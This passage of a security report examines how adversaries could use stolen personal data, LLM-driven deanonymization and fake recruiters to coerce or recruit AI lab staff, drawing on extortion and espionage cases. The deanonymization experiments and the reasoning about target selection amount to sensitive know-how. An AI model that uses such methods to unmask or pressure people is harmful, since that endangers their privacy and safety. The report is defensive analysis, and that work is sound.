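These sources are a much weaker guide to what each person can access. A paper may appear months after the work, by which time its author may have moved to another team. Labs also publish little about their most valuable methods, so the people who know them best may be hard to identify from outside. An adversary who relies on public lists will find the well-known researchers first, who may not be the ones who could copy the model weights.

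### Putting names to anonymous writing

When their names are not attached, people ask strangers about debt, illness, divorce, or whether to quit a job they hate. Several recent experiments tested how well language models can draw personal facts from such writing or work out who wrote it. Du, Li and colleagues (*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, 2025) had models infer traits from social media posts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) gave AI agents web access and asked them to name the people behind online accounts. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) did much the same with interview transcripts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave models a single text and no web access.

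| Study | Sample | Result | Errors and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 220 Twitter accounts, with names and places masked | 83 to 90 percent of inferred traits correct for academic researchers, depending on the model | Works best on people who post a lot |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, with direct identifiers removed | 226 correct names (67 percent) | 25 wrong names, and no answer for most of the rest; these users had not tried to hide |
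| Wen and Li | 822 invented interviews based on real people | 47 to 48 percent correct for the five best setups | 3 to 11 percent of high-confidence answers wrong in the six strongest setups with web search; all the subjects had public web pages |
| Desai and colleagues | 15,136 confidential reviews of machine learning papers from 2020 | 55 percent of reviews matched to the right reviewer by the best model | On public texts, 13 percent of answers wrong when the model reported at least 25 percent confidence |

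The reviews that Desai and colleagues used are the closest match to lab staff's writing, because machine learning researchers wrote them and they were unpublished. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also identified a co-author of 46 percent of new papers on language processing. It identified the account behind 31 percent of Reddit comments, and 69 percent when the commenter had posted more than 500 times in the past year. A correct answer in the Reddit test was a username, which may not lead to a real name.

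Success in identifying anonymous authors depended heavily on how much they had already published. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, failed to identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. A famous researcher who complains anonymously about her employer therefore takes a bigger risk than a junior engineer doing the same who has published nothing.

Identification rates are lower for real anonymous people. In December 2025, Anthropic released interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Wen and Li could verify 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, but the true figure may be higher because nobody has a list of the correct identities to check against. Scientists who described their own research were easier to identify, presumably because their papers are public. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reported 6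 identifications from 24 such interviews, and Lermen and colleagues later reported 9 from 33, plus 2 apparent mistakes.

Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who shared sensitive information tended to reveal fewer identifying details. But when the researchers took the ten users who were easiest to identify, they narrowed each to fewer than five LinkedIn profiles. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left a single match, and that person's posts had also revealed a marital status and a past family trauma. A blackmailer would look for that combination of a name and a painful secret, though ten hand-picked users cannot show how common it is.

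Errors matter more for coercion than for advertising. In the Hacker News test, one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong. An advertiser can ignore that error rate, but an intelligence officer who threatens the wrong engineer has revealed the operation to a stranger.

The obvious defenses offer limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, and at least one model still identified 85 percent of them. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI gives only partial protection, and they note that deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

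### Recruiters who are not recruiters

An adversary can also get the target to supply the information herself. In June 2026, the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that Chinese military intelligence was using LinkedIn and similar sites to recruit people. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026), its targets were government and military staff and anyone with "classified or privileged information". The last phrase is broad enough to cover an AI engineer who has never worked for a government.

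The agencies described fake consultancies and think tanks that claim to be based outside China and advertise ordinary jobs. According to the security company Bitdefender, the recruiters rank applicants' resumes by likely access to sensitive information, then ask about government contacts in online interviews. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the recruiters ask candidates to write reports, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of dollars, and move the conversation to a platform they call more secure.

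Also in June, US authorities announced that they had seized the websites of 13 such firms. According to ClearanceJobs (2026), investigators allege that the scheme began in late 2023 and used AI-generated profile photos, stolen identities and cryptocurrency payments. Warning signs for candidates include unusually high pay for a research report and requests for "exclusive" or "insider" information. According to ASIS International, a Washington think tank had already linked four fake consulting firms on LinkedIn to one Chinese company in 2025.

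Most of these warnings concern people with government backgrounds, and none of the published descriptions mentions a frontier lab employee. Lab employees may still be targets. An analyst quoted in the Air Force Test Center's *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DoD employees* said that anyone who has had access to sensitive material, "classified or not", is a potential target. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, has said that foreign actors often seek private companies' source code and research data. He described assignments that start with harmless work, such as a policy analysis, and escalate to requests for company secrets.

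In the Justice Department's announcement of the seizures, Rozhavsky said that Chinese intelligence was trying to "trick, recruit, or coerce" clearance holders. The reported tactics look much more like trickery and recruitment than coercion. ClearanceJobs reports that recruiters eventually "pressured" candidates for confidential material, but it describes no threats. The scheme could still make threats possible, because recruiters could use a payment for an employer's secrets as leverage against the person who accepted it. That leverage would not exist until the target took the money, so it could not have come from a data broker or breached database.

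### Why the combination matters more than any one leak

A fact that describes thousands of people can still help to identify one of them. Lermen and colleagues cite an old estimate that ZIP code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. In a hypothetical lab with 3,000 technical employees, a detail that fits one in 20 leaves 150 people, a second that fits one in 10 leaves 15, and a third that fits one in 15 leaves one person. None of these details needs to be secret. Real details narrow the field more slowly because they overlap. For instance, people who studied at the same university often work in the same specialty.

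Mistakes also accumulate as records are linked. If an adversary links four records about a person and each of the three links has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 73 percent. Additional details can confirm a match, as age and language did for the Reddit user whom Du and colleagues identified. But checking takes effort, and a recruiter who only wants to send a plausible job offer can skip it. Someone planning to threaten a particular person has to be much surer of the match, which probably limits how many people an adversary would threaten.

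An engineer may struggle to judge her own exposure because the letter from a breached company describes only what that company lost. A stolen license scan becomes more dangerous when someone matches it with a broker's estimate of her income, a profile that names her employer and an old post about her divorce. If she once worked for the government, stolen personnel files may also reveal her past assignments. She can pay a data-removal service to take down some broker listings, but the service cannot recall copies that brokers have already sold.

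She has more control over what she publishes about her work. She loses little by leaving project details off a profile, but she would give up much of her career by keeping her name off papers. Few researchers will do that to guard against spying that may never happen.

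## Cases in which stolen personal data was used against people

Criminals have repeatedly used stolen personal data to threaten the people it describes. None of the cases below involves an AI lab, but they give some idea of how such threats work and how often they succeed. There is much less public evidence about what states have done with stolen files, including the clearance files from 2015.

### Vastaamo's patients

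In November 2018, Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into a poorly protected server belonging to Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and copied a database on about 33,000 patients, including notes on their sessions. The fullest account is the judgment of the district court that convicted him, *Tuomio R23 3965* (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus, 2024).

Kivimäki waited almost two years before using the files. On September 28, 2020, he demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about €366,000, from Vastaamo in return for not publishing them. The company refused. The police sent him 0.1 bitcoin as a decoy, and the court found it very likely that the money had reached his bank account. On October 21 and 22, he published the records of 100 patients a day. On October 23, a mistake in his commands put the whole database online for an hour and 41 minutes. The next day he emailed the patients, demanding €200 or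 €500 in cryptocurrency from each and threatening to publish their files.

The court convicted him of 20,745 attempted extortions of patients and 20 completed ones. About one patient in a thousand paid, and he made at most €10,000 from them. The number of payments may be higher, because patients who paid had good reason to keep it secret and the police had not finished tracing payments by the time of the trial. But even if several times as many patients paid, they would be a tiny share of those he tried to extort.

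This threat was weaker than most because Kivimäki was asking patients to trust him a day after he had put their files online. Vastaamo had also already announced the breach, so patients could learn that thousands of others were in the same position. The low payment rate doesn't mean that they were indifferent. The district court said that, in human terms, the publication and the attempted extortions had been worse for the victims than the 20 completed extortions, although the law treats the completed ones as the most serious.

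While he was publishing the files, Kivimäki searched them for words connected with police officers, politicians and famous people, which may be the part of the judgment most relevant to lab employees. A forum post under the extortionist's pseudonym then listed police officers' email addresses. Kivimäki wanted money, but within days he had sorted therapy records by occupation. He used the result for publicity, and the charges describe no attempt to make an officer do anything except pay. A spy could sort the same files by employer, so lab employees have good reason not to give a therapist their work email address.

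In February 2026, an appeal court upheld every count of Aleksanteri Kivimäki's conviction and raised his sentence from six years and three months to six years and eleven months, MTV Uutiset reported. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal on July 13, and police announced that they were looking for him, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). He had been free since September 2025 because he had already spent most of his sentence in custody awaiting the outcome. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* adds that his lawyer believes he is abroad and that he has denied the crimes throughout. Prosecutors have also charged an American with aiding the attempted extortion of the psychotherapy company, which he denies, according to The Record's *US national charged in Finnish psychotherapy center extortion*.

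### Ashley Madison's users

In July 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team said they had stolen the user data of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs, and threatened to publish it unless the owner closed the site. The site stayed open, and they published the data in August. According to Hunt, a security researcher, it contained 31 million email addresses and, for many users, payment records and sexual preferences. Hunt's readers forwarded him dozens of blackmail emails.

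Once the data was public, people who weren't hackers could also use it for blackmail. SC Magazine reported that the senders of one set of emails threatened to use automated systems, which may not have existed, to tell each user's family and friends within three days. Because the senders had asked everyone for the same amount, a researcher at Cloudmark, an email security company, tried to estimate how many people had paid by looking for payments of that size in bitcoin's public ledger. He found 67 suspicious payments and inferred that perhaps 40 percent of them, worth about $6,400 in total, came from victims, according to The Washington Times (2015).

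That would be about 27 people, a statistical estimate that the researcher himself called inconclusive. Nobody knows how many emails went out, so a compliance rate can't be calculated. In *Do Extortionists Get Paid?*, Ullrich (2015) expected that recipients often ignored such emails and noted that many attempts go unreported. The Impact Team's members remain unknown, so no court has convicted anyone of the theft.

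A threat to reveal a secret can work even after the secret is public, as long as the person whose reaction the target fears doesn't know it yet. This qualifies the first section's claim that the information must still be secret. Ashley Madison users' data was already on the internet, but some users apparently paid anyway because their spouses might not have looked. Similarly, a lab can promise not to punish an engineer for an affair, but it can't control how her husband would react.

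The Ashley Madison leak also stayed useful to extortionists for years. Trend Micro's *New Extortion Campaign Threatens Victims of the 2015 Ashley Madison Breach* described new threats about five years later, though the company could not tell whether the senders had the data. Trend Micro also warned that criminals might use such data to try to break into the companies where victims work, but that warning is not evidence that anyone has done so.

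### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

In what the industry calls a wrench attack, criminals threaten or hurt someone until that person hands over cryptocurrency. The method suits thieves because no bank can reverse the transfer. Fortune (2026) reported 72 documented attacks in 2025, up 75 percent from 2024. According to Unchained, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted 30 in France alone in the first half of 2026, with more than $30 million taken. Both counts leave out attacks that never became public.

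It is harder to find out how the attackers chose their victims. The strongest public link to official data is a French case in which prosecutors accuse a tax employee of selling people's details to criminals. Investigators found that she had searched the tax authority's system for cryptocurrency specialists and investors, according to IMI Daily's *French Tax Official Sold Cryptocurrency Investor Data to Criminal Networks*. She has been in custody since June 30, 2025, on charges of criminal conspiracy and complicity in violence against a public official. She admits providing data but says she did not know what the buyers planned, according to Torpey's *French Tax Agent Allegedly Sold Personal Data of Crypto Users to Criminals*. The case still had no trial date in August 2026, according to Schilli's *Crypto Tax Data Privacy* (2026).

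In the main attack Torpey describes, criminals allegedly used the data to assault a prison officer and his wife at home, in a dispute over mobile phones smuggled into a cell. The searches suggest that the woman who ran them was also helping someone find cryptocurrency investors, but they don't show that any investor was attacked. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The prison officer is also the closer parallel to an AI lab employee. If the prosecutors are right, criminals angry about something at his workplace bought his home details from an official who was entitled to look them up. They did not need to hack anything, and he could not have kept his address out of the tax system.

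A separate breach at the French tax agency exposed data on about 678,000 taxpayers, and the data is reportedly for sale on dark web marketplaces. Unchained reports that 386 of those taxpayers had declared income above €1 million. Such a list would help robbers choose targets, but a leak and a wave of attacks in the same country do not prove that the attackers used the leak. Criminals can also find wealthy people in other ways. One of the victims in Fortune's report was an influencer, whom they could have picked from social media.

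Attackers also target people by mistake. On January 25, three men in France tortured a 74-year-old man for 16 hours because they believed they could get $3.5 million in cryptocurrency from his son. They gave up when they discovered that the son did not trade cryptocurrency.

### Threats against staff to make a company pay

ShinyHunters, which claimed the FBI breach, has also used personal data to pressure companies through their employees. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in February that a gang calling itself Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters harassed executives and their families after stealing a company's data. Its methods included swatting, a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home. Some companies were reportedly paying, perhaps as much to stop the personal attacks as to contain the data. An expert on the group advised companies to say only that they would not pay,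 because any further contact encouraged more harassment.

On May 15, the FBI issued a public warning about ShinyHunters after an attack on a learning platform used by schools and universities. The FBI did not name the platform, but *FBI warns students and staff that ShinyHunters may come knocking* (Cluley, 2026) identifies it as Canvas. The FBI's *ShinyHunters* (2026) describes threatening texts and phone calls to victims and their relatives and, in some cases, swatting. It also warns that extortionists may claim to have embarrassing photographs or videos that "frequently do not exist".

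The FBI's statement is good evidence that the group uses these tactics, because the bureau investigates such crimes and spoke on the record. It does not show how well the tactics work, because the FBI did not say how many people the group had threatened or how many had paid.

An extortionist can threaten someone with material that nobody ever stole. Even harmless-looking data, such as a real home address from one leak, makes it easier to believe a false claim about photographs from another, and the target may have no quick way to check. The FBI advises people not to pay or reply, to verify any contact through a channel they already know, and to keep the messages and report them.

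A company's records about its staff can also be used for extortion. In March 2026, a federal jury convicted Cameron Curry of six counts of sending communications meant to extort a technology company based in Washington, D.C., according to *Federal Jury Convicts Charlotte Man For Cyber Extortion Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of North Carolina. Hanson (2026) reports in *Jury Finds Tech Co. Data Analyst Guilty Of Extortion Scheme* that Curry, a contract data analyst at the company, had threatened to disclose employees' and executives' personal information unless he received $2.5 million.

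Criminals could use these methods on an AI lab with little change. They would be demanding money from the company, so they would not need to find the few engineers who can copy the model weights. Threats against a recruiter or an accountant might frighten the company's managers just as much.

### The 2015 clearance files

The best-known reports about how the OPM files were later used describe foreign spies identifying people from stolen data. In August 2015, the Los Angeles Times reported that Chinese and Russian intelligence services were combining stolen databases, including clearance applications, to identify American intelligence officers. Two US officials told the newspaper that at least one network of engineers and scientists who helped undercover officers abroad had been compromised as a result. In December 2020, Foreign Policy, citing three former US officials, reported that Chinese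 intelligence had been quickly identifying undercover CIA officers as they arrived in African and European countries.

Both reports deserve some weight, because several officials gave similar accounts to experienced reporters. They are still much weaker evidence than the Vastaamo judgment, because most of the sources were unnamed and no outsider can check how they knew which stolen database had exposed an officer.

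Foreign Policy's sources first noticed the pattern around 2013, but hackers took the clearance files from OPM's network between July 2014 and March 2015, so those files cannot explain the earliest identifications. They may have helped with later ones, alongside the stolen travel and health records that the officials also suspected.

Neither report describes a foreign government using the files to blackmail someone, and no such case has become well known. OPM officially stated that it had no information suggesting misuse, but that was only about three months after it noticed the theft. A victim such as an intelligence officer would also have been more likely to report a threat to her own agency's security office or the FBI than to OPM.

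The public evidence therefore moderately supports the claim that China used stolen data to identify American officers, and more weakly supports the claim that the OPM files in particular made this possible. The claim that China used those files to coerce people rests only on what the files contain and the reasonable suspicion that an intelligence service would try.

### Why a state might make fewer threats

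Kivimäki could send 20,000 threats because each one took him almost no effort. He needed nothing more from patients once they paid, and a refusal did him little extra harm. A spy who wants a lab's secrets would have fewer targets and more to lose from a refusal. If 200 people at the lab had useful access and gave in as rarely as Vastaamo's patients paid, threatening all of them would yield 0.2 compliant employees on average, and any one of the others could alert the company.

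The Vastaamo rate is not a reliable forecast, because a state can tailor a threat to one person and make it far more frightening, but its demand would also be much harder to meet than a €200 payment. The comparison suggests a state would threaten few people and choose them carefully.

A state may also need cooperation to last. Vastaamo's patients had to comply only once, but someone passing on a lab's research methods might have to comply for months and could confess to a colleague on any day. A person who likes the money or believes in the cause has less reason to confess. An intelligence service might therefore gain more from a stolen clearance file by using it to find someone who would welcome an offer than to find someone it could frighten.

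This argument has two weak points. An adversary needs to copy model weights only once, so it does not need a lasting relationship. Also, a government with power over an employee's relatives can make threats with little effort and repeat them for as long as it likes.

The lack of well-known blackmail cases is consistent with this account, but it could also mean that cases occur and stay hidden. People who give in have strong reasons to keep quiet. Those who refuse may report the threat to an agency that classifies it, and prosecutors may avoid a trial that would reveal how investigators learned of the blackmail.

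The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against a large campaign of state threats than against a small one. If each threat had a 10 percent chance of eventually becoming public, the chance that no case would ever surface would be about 1 in 38,000 for a state that threatened 100 people, and 59 percent for one that threatened five. The 10 percent is invented, and real cases are not independent, since one agency might decide to keep all of them secret. Still, more than 24,000 people reported receiving extortion demands in the Vastaamo case, and a campaign against clearance holders on a similar scale would be very hard to hide.

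The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence that the 2015 files weren't used for mass blackmail, but it does little to rule out a handful of cases. It is even weaker evidence that lab employees weren't blackmailed, because foreign governments have had strong reasons to care about their work for only some of the years since the theft.

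## Espionage and intimidation cases at technology and AI companies

Five cases involving American technology companies have enough public detail to examine whether personal data was used to choose the target, whether the target was threatened, and what was taken. US authorities have not publicly alleged in any of these cases that a foreign government forced an employee to hand something over. Two of the cases, at OpenAI and Google, involve companies that build frontier models. Only the Google and Twitter cases have led to convictions, so much of the information about the other three is allegation.

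### Surveillance of Palantir employees

The case closest to coercion is the prosecution of Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian. On November 18, 2026, the Justice Department announced his indictment for conspiring to act as an agent of Russia, acting as a foreign agent without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The indictment describes the target only as a large technology and defense company whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Reuters and the BBC identified it as Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the Pentagon, according to Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026). Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) reported that he has been in custody since his first court appearance on November 2. He faces up to 21 years in prison,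 and the case has not gone to trial.

*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the court papers. Prosecutors allege that Russian handlers recruited D'iu over Telegram and sent him "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive. The packages listed each person's relatives, career history and home address, with an assessment of the person's "strengths and weaknesses". D'iu then posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. All four addresses that investigators found in the handlers' messages belonged to Palantir employees, and Durns adds that the FBI recovered a notebook containing ten addresses.

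If the allegations are true, the operation used personal data to find and approach specific people, but published reports do not explain where the handlers got it. Data brokers and social media could have supplied the information about addresses, relatives and careers. D'iu's own accounts showed Google searches for employees' home addresses, which he would hardly have needed if he had a complete stolen file. The assessments of strengths and weaknesses are more worrying than the addresses because they suggest that someone had begun to consider how to handle each employee. No public evidence connects the assessments to the government or commercial breaches.

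Around September 3, D'iu allegedly followed a woman from the Palo Alto office for nearly 30 miles toward San Francisco, running a red light as she tried to get away from him. She called 911 and found a police patrol car. The police report described her as in emotional distress. D'iu told police he wanted to ask her on a date. Palantir's security footage shows his rented car outside the office on the preceding days and may show him trying to follow two other employees.

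The US attorney called this "a state-sponsored operation to target and harass employees", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). Harassment becomes coercion only when someone demands something, and no published account describes D'iu or his handlers asking an employee for anything. They may have wanted to frighten people for helping Ukraine, or to learn enough to approach or hack them later. A car chase seems ill-suited to secret recruitment, but the pursuit may simply have been clumsy, since the FBI told reporters that the case fits Russia's growing use of "disposable agents", who are often not professionals.

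D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens at two cafés near the office. He also allegedly carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from employees nearby. It is unclear from the filings whether the equipment collected anything.

The woman's call started the investigation. After police questioned him, D'iu changed cars, bought a new SIM card and left California for several weeks on his handlers' orders, then returned. Authorities arrested him on October 30, eight weeks after the pursuit. The woman knew nothing about target packages, and she only had to notice that a man was following her, not identify him as a spy. Most technical employees could do the same, though a less conspicuous operation would have given her less to report.

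D'iu received three cash payments of $15,000, an amount that any intelligence service and many criminal groups could afford. He told investigators that Russia was targeting Palantir because the company was helping Ukraine. Palantir is not a frontier lab, but a lab whose models an army uses in a war could attract similar attention, even from a country with no interest in copying its technology.

### The recording device at OpenAI

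Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, is charged with one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors say he hid a recorder in toilet paper and left it behind the television in a conference room that executives used. IANS reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Prosecutors say that what he intended to do with them "remains under investigation". He has pleaded not guilty.

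Much of the public argument has been about Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. On October 19, 2026, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that throughout 2025 and 2026 he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative. In May, the royal allegedly wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning he agreed.

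*OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites WIRED for those messages, which would show recruitment at most and could show an ordinary job offer. Governments and companies try to hire AI engineers, and many engineers would consider working in their home country. The messages would look much more serious if investigators found that he had sent the royal any recordings, which prosecutors have not publicly alleged.

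The Saudi consulate offered to help fund Alfozan's release, and the Saudi government allegedly bought his wife and infant son a ticket home a few days after his arrest. Prosecutors cited this help as a reason to think he might flee. Bringing an employee's family home puts them within a government's reach, whatever its intentions, but nobody has publicly alleged that Saudi Arabia threatened Alfozan or his family.

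In November, Alfozan's lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors answered that the defense wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Alfozan was to put up half the money, with three longtime friends guaranteeing the rest (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, and the court scheduled a hearing for December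 3.

This is the clearest accusation that an employee spied inside a frontier lab's offices, but it does not support the fear that stolen data will be used to coerce lab staff. No one has publicly alleged that a leaked file was involved, or that anyone threatened him or used a secret to pressure him. If the accusation is true, the recordings captured executives' conversations, but it is unclear whether anyone else heard them.

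### Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. Megaspeed supplies AI computing and was a customer of Nvidia, which designs chips central to AI development. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), US officials were watching her as part of a chip-smuggling investigation when they noticed her close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. The article adds that officials reportedly believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited her.

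Jensen Huang acknowledged to Nvidia's board that he had been intimate with her, and he resigned in mid-November. Reports describe no criminal charge against either of them over the relationship, and a Justice Department official said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

Several parties have issued denials, which cover different things:

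- Jensen Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, said that he never gave her confidential information, did not believe she was a spy, and never received a government warning about her.
- China called the spying claim unsubstantiated and a smear campaign, AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported.
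- Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says that she has had no role there since August 2025, according to Constantin (2026), in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*.

Only China's denial contradicts the central claim that Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence. The claim could be true even if Jensen Huang told her nothing and suspected nothing. The public evidence for it comes from officials whose reasoning outsiders cannot check. One source told reporters that she was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026). That fits the claim, but a Chinese citizen at the center of an international scandal might also go home for other reasons.

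Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring back Jensen Huang to lead the company, days after its chair said that it did not intend to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before the company announced it (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In its announcement on November 23, Nvidia said that the board was satisfied with Huang's candor and, after input from senior US officials, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The board reached this view before it had all the facts, as a committee of independent directors is still investigating. Some senators remain unconvinced. Pete Ricketts told Huang at the hearing, "I don't believe a single word that you say."

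Nobody needs a breached database to identify the head of a major technology company as a target. A hidden affair or debt gives anyone who knows about it something to threaten an executive with.

A company would want to hear about such an affair early, but that is hard when the person involved is in charge. Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". A junior engineer has less power to ignore a warning but may fear losing the job, which Jensen Huang got back within about ten days.

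### Linwei Ding at Google

The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced Linwei Ding's indictment on four counts of stealing trade secrets and alleged that he had secretly worked for two companies in China while employed at Google. On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to IANS, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

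The 2,000 pages Ding took concerned Google's AI infrastructure, the kind of know-how a rival would need to train large models. Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said when Ding was indicted that he had been "secretly trying to go into business with Chinese competitors" (Justice Department). On that account, Ding was looking for partners himself, so nobody needed stolen personal data to find him.

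None of the public statements about the case mentions a threat, a hidden debt or pressure on his relatives. A lab that looked only for employees vulnerable to blackmail might have had no reason to look at Ding. Limits on how much one person can copy would have been more useful, because they work whatever the motive.

### Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter

In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleged that they helped obtain private information from users' accounts and give it to Saudi representatives. A jury later convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of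 spying for Saudi Arabia*.

Abouammo managed media partnerships for the Middle East. According to Scripps News, he began working for Saudi Arabia in 2014, a week after meeting a foreign official in London, and received $100,000 in wire transfers and a watch worth about $20,000. Saudi Arabia recruited him with money, and the official could have known about him without stolen data because his job put him in touch with important people in the region. He was also a US citizen, so a company that worried only about foreign nationals would have overlooked him.

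The people at greatest risk of coercion in this case were Twitter's users, whose personal data the agents were stealing. The US attorney in San Francisco said the agents had searched Twitter's systems for information about "known Saudi critics and thousands of other Twitter users" (Burnson, 2019, *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged in Saudi Government Spy Plot*). A government that wants to silence a critic can use an email address or phone number to identify them, then threaten the critic or their family.

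Frontier labs hold similar material. People tell chatbots about their politics, health and marriages, and a repressive government might value those conversations more than a model's weights. A spy who wanted them would look for an employee who can open user records, such as someone investigating abuse reports, rather than one who trains models. No government is publicly known to have recruited a lab employee for this purpose, but at least one has paid Twitter employees for similar access.

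### Threats through relatives abroad

Transnational repression means a government's threats against people abroad, and it often works through their relatives. This kind of coercion should most worry an engineer like Dana, the hypothetical employee whose parents live under such a government. PBS reported on the arrest of a Saudi man who allegedly used fake accounts to threaten the kingdom's critics. In the same report, PBS noted signs of a wider US investigation into online harassment of Saudi dissidents and their relatives, and described a plot by people acting for China to stalk and harass dissidents in the United States.

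In one of the best-documented cases of pressure through a relative, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men in 2023 for their parts in a Chinese campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to return to China. Prosecutors said the organizers had flown his elderly father from China to pass on a threat. Later, someone left a note at his house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison.

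That was coercion, because the organizers threatened a particular man's family to make him do something. But they wanted him to return home, and the Saudi campaigns described by PBS targeted critics. A demand for technical secrets is harder to meet. A dissident can comply by staying quiet, which the government can easily check. An engineer has to break the law, get past the company's controls and deliver something the government's own experts consider useful. Some people who would stop posting to protect their parents would not steal model weights to protect them, though others might do almost anything.

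None of these cases involving relatives concerns a frontier lab, and the targets were dissidents or a former official, not AI researchers. The lack of known cases involving AI researchers is weak evidence about how often governments threaten engineers' families. Dissidents often publicize threats because publicity is part of their work and may protect them. An engineer has more reason to stay quiet, because speaking up could endanger her parents and make her employer suspicious.

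### The New York Times investigation and the disbanded strike force

On December 2, 2026, The New York Times reported that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. According to IANS's summary, the evidence included the account of a woman approaching the Google engineer at a New York gym, which a second person confirmed. The newspaper also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all advised staff about these approaches in 2026. Its interviews are good evidence that companies are worried, but they cannot establish how many attempts there have been.

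The Times, citing six people, also reported that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. The Justice and Commerce Departments had created it in early 2023 to stop adversaries from acquiring sensitive American technology. Its first five cases, announced that May with four arrests, concerned transfers to China, Russia and Iran, according to Axios' *DOJ arrests 4 people in cases of U.S. tech theft* (2023). The strike force had charged 25 cases by the end of 2024.

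A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. In a June memorandum, the president told agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting personnel. In November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI. These measures may replace some of the strike force's work, but misuse of AI is a different problem from theft of the technology behind it.

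The change also makes future case counts harder to interpret. If fewer prosecutors work on technology theft, fewer cases will reach court, even if spies are just as active.

### The cases compared

The table shows the status of the cases as of early December 2026. Claims marked "alleged" have not been tried in court. The last row covers the gym approach.

| Case | Status | Was personal data used to choose or approach the target? | Was there coercion? | Was anything taken? |
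|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir: Igor D'iu | Indicted and in custody | Yes, allegedly: addresses, relatives and assessments of character; source unknown | Alleged stalking and harassment, but no reported demand | Allegedly photographs of laptop screens; unclear whether the Wi-Fi equipment collected data |
| OpenAI: Abdulrahman Alfozan | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seeking to revoke his release | No public allegation | No public allegation | Alleged recordings of conversations; unclear whether anyone else received them |
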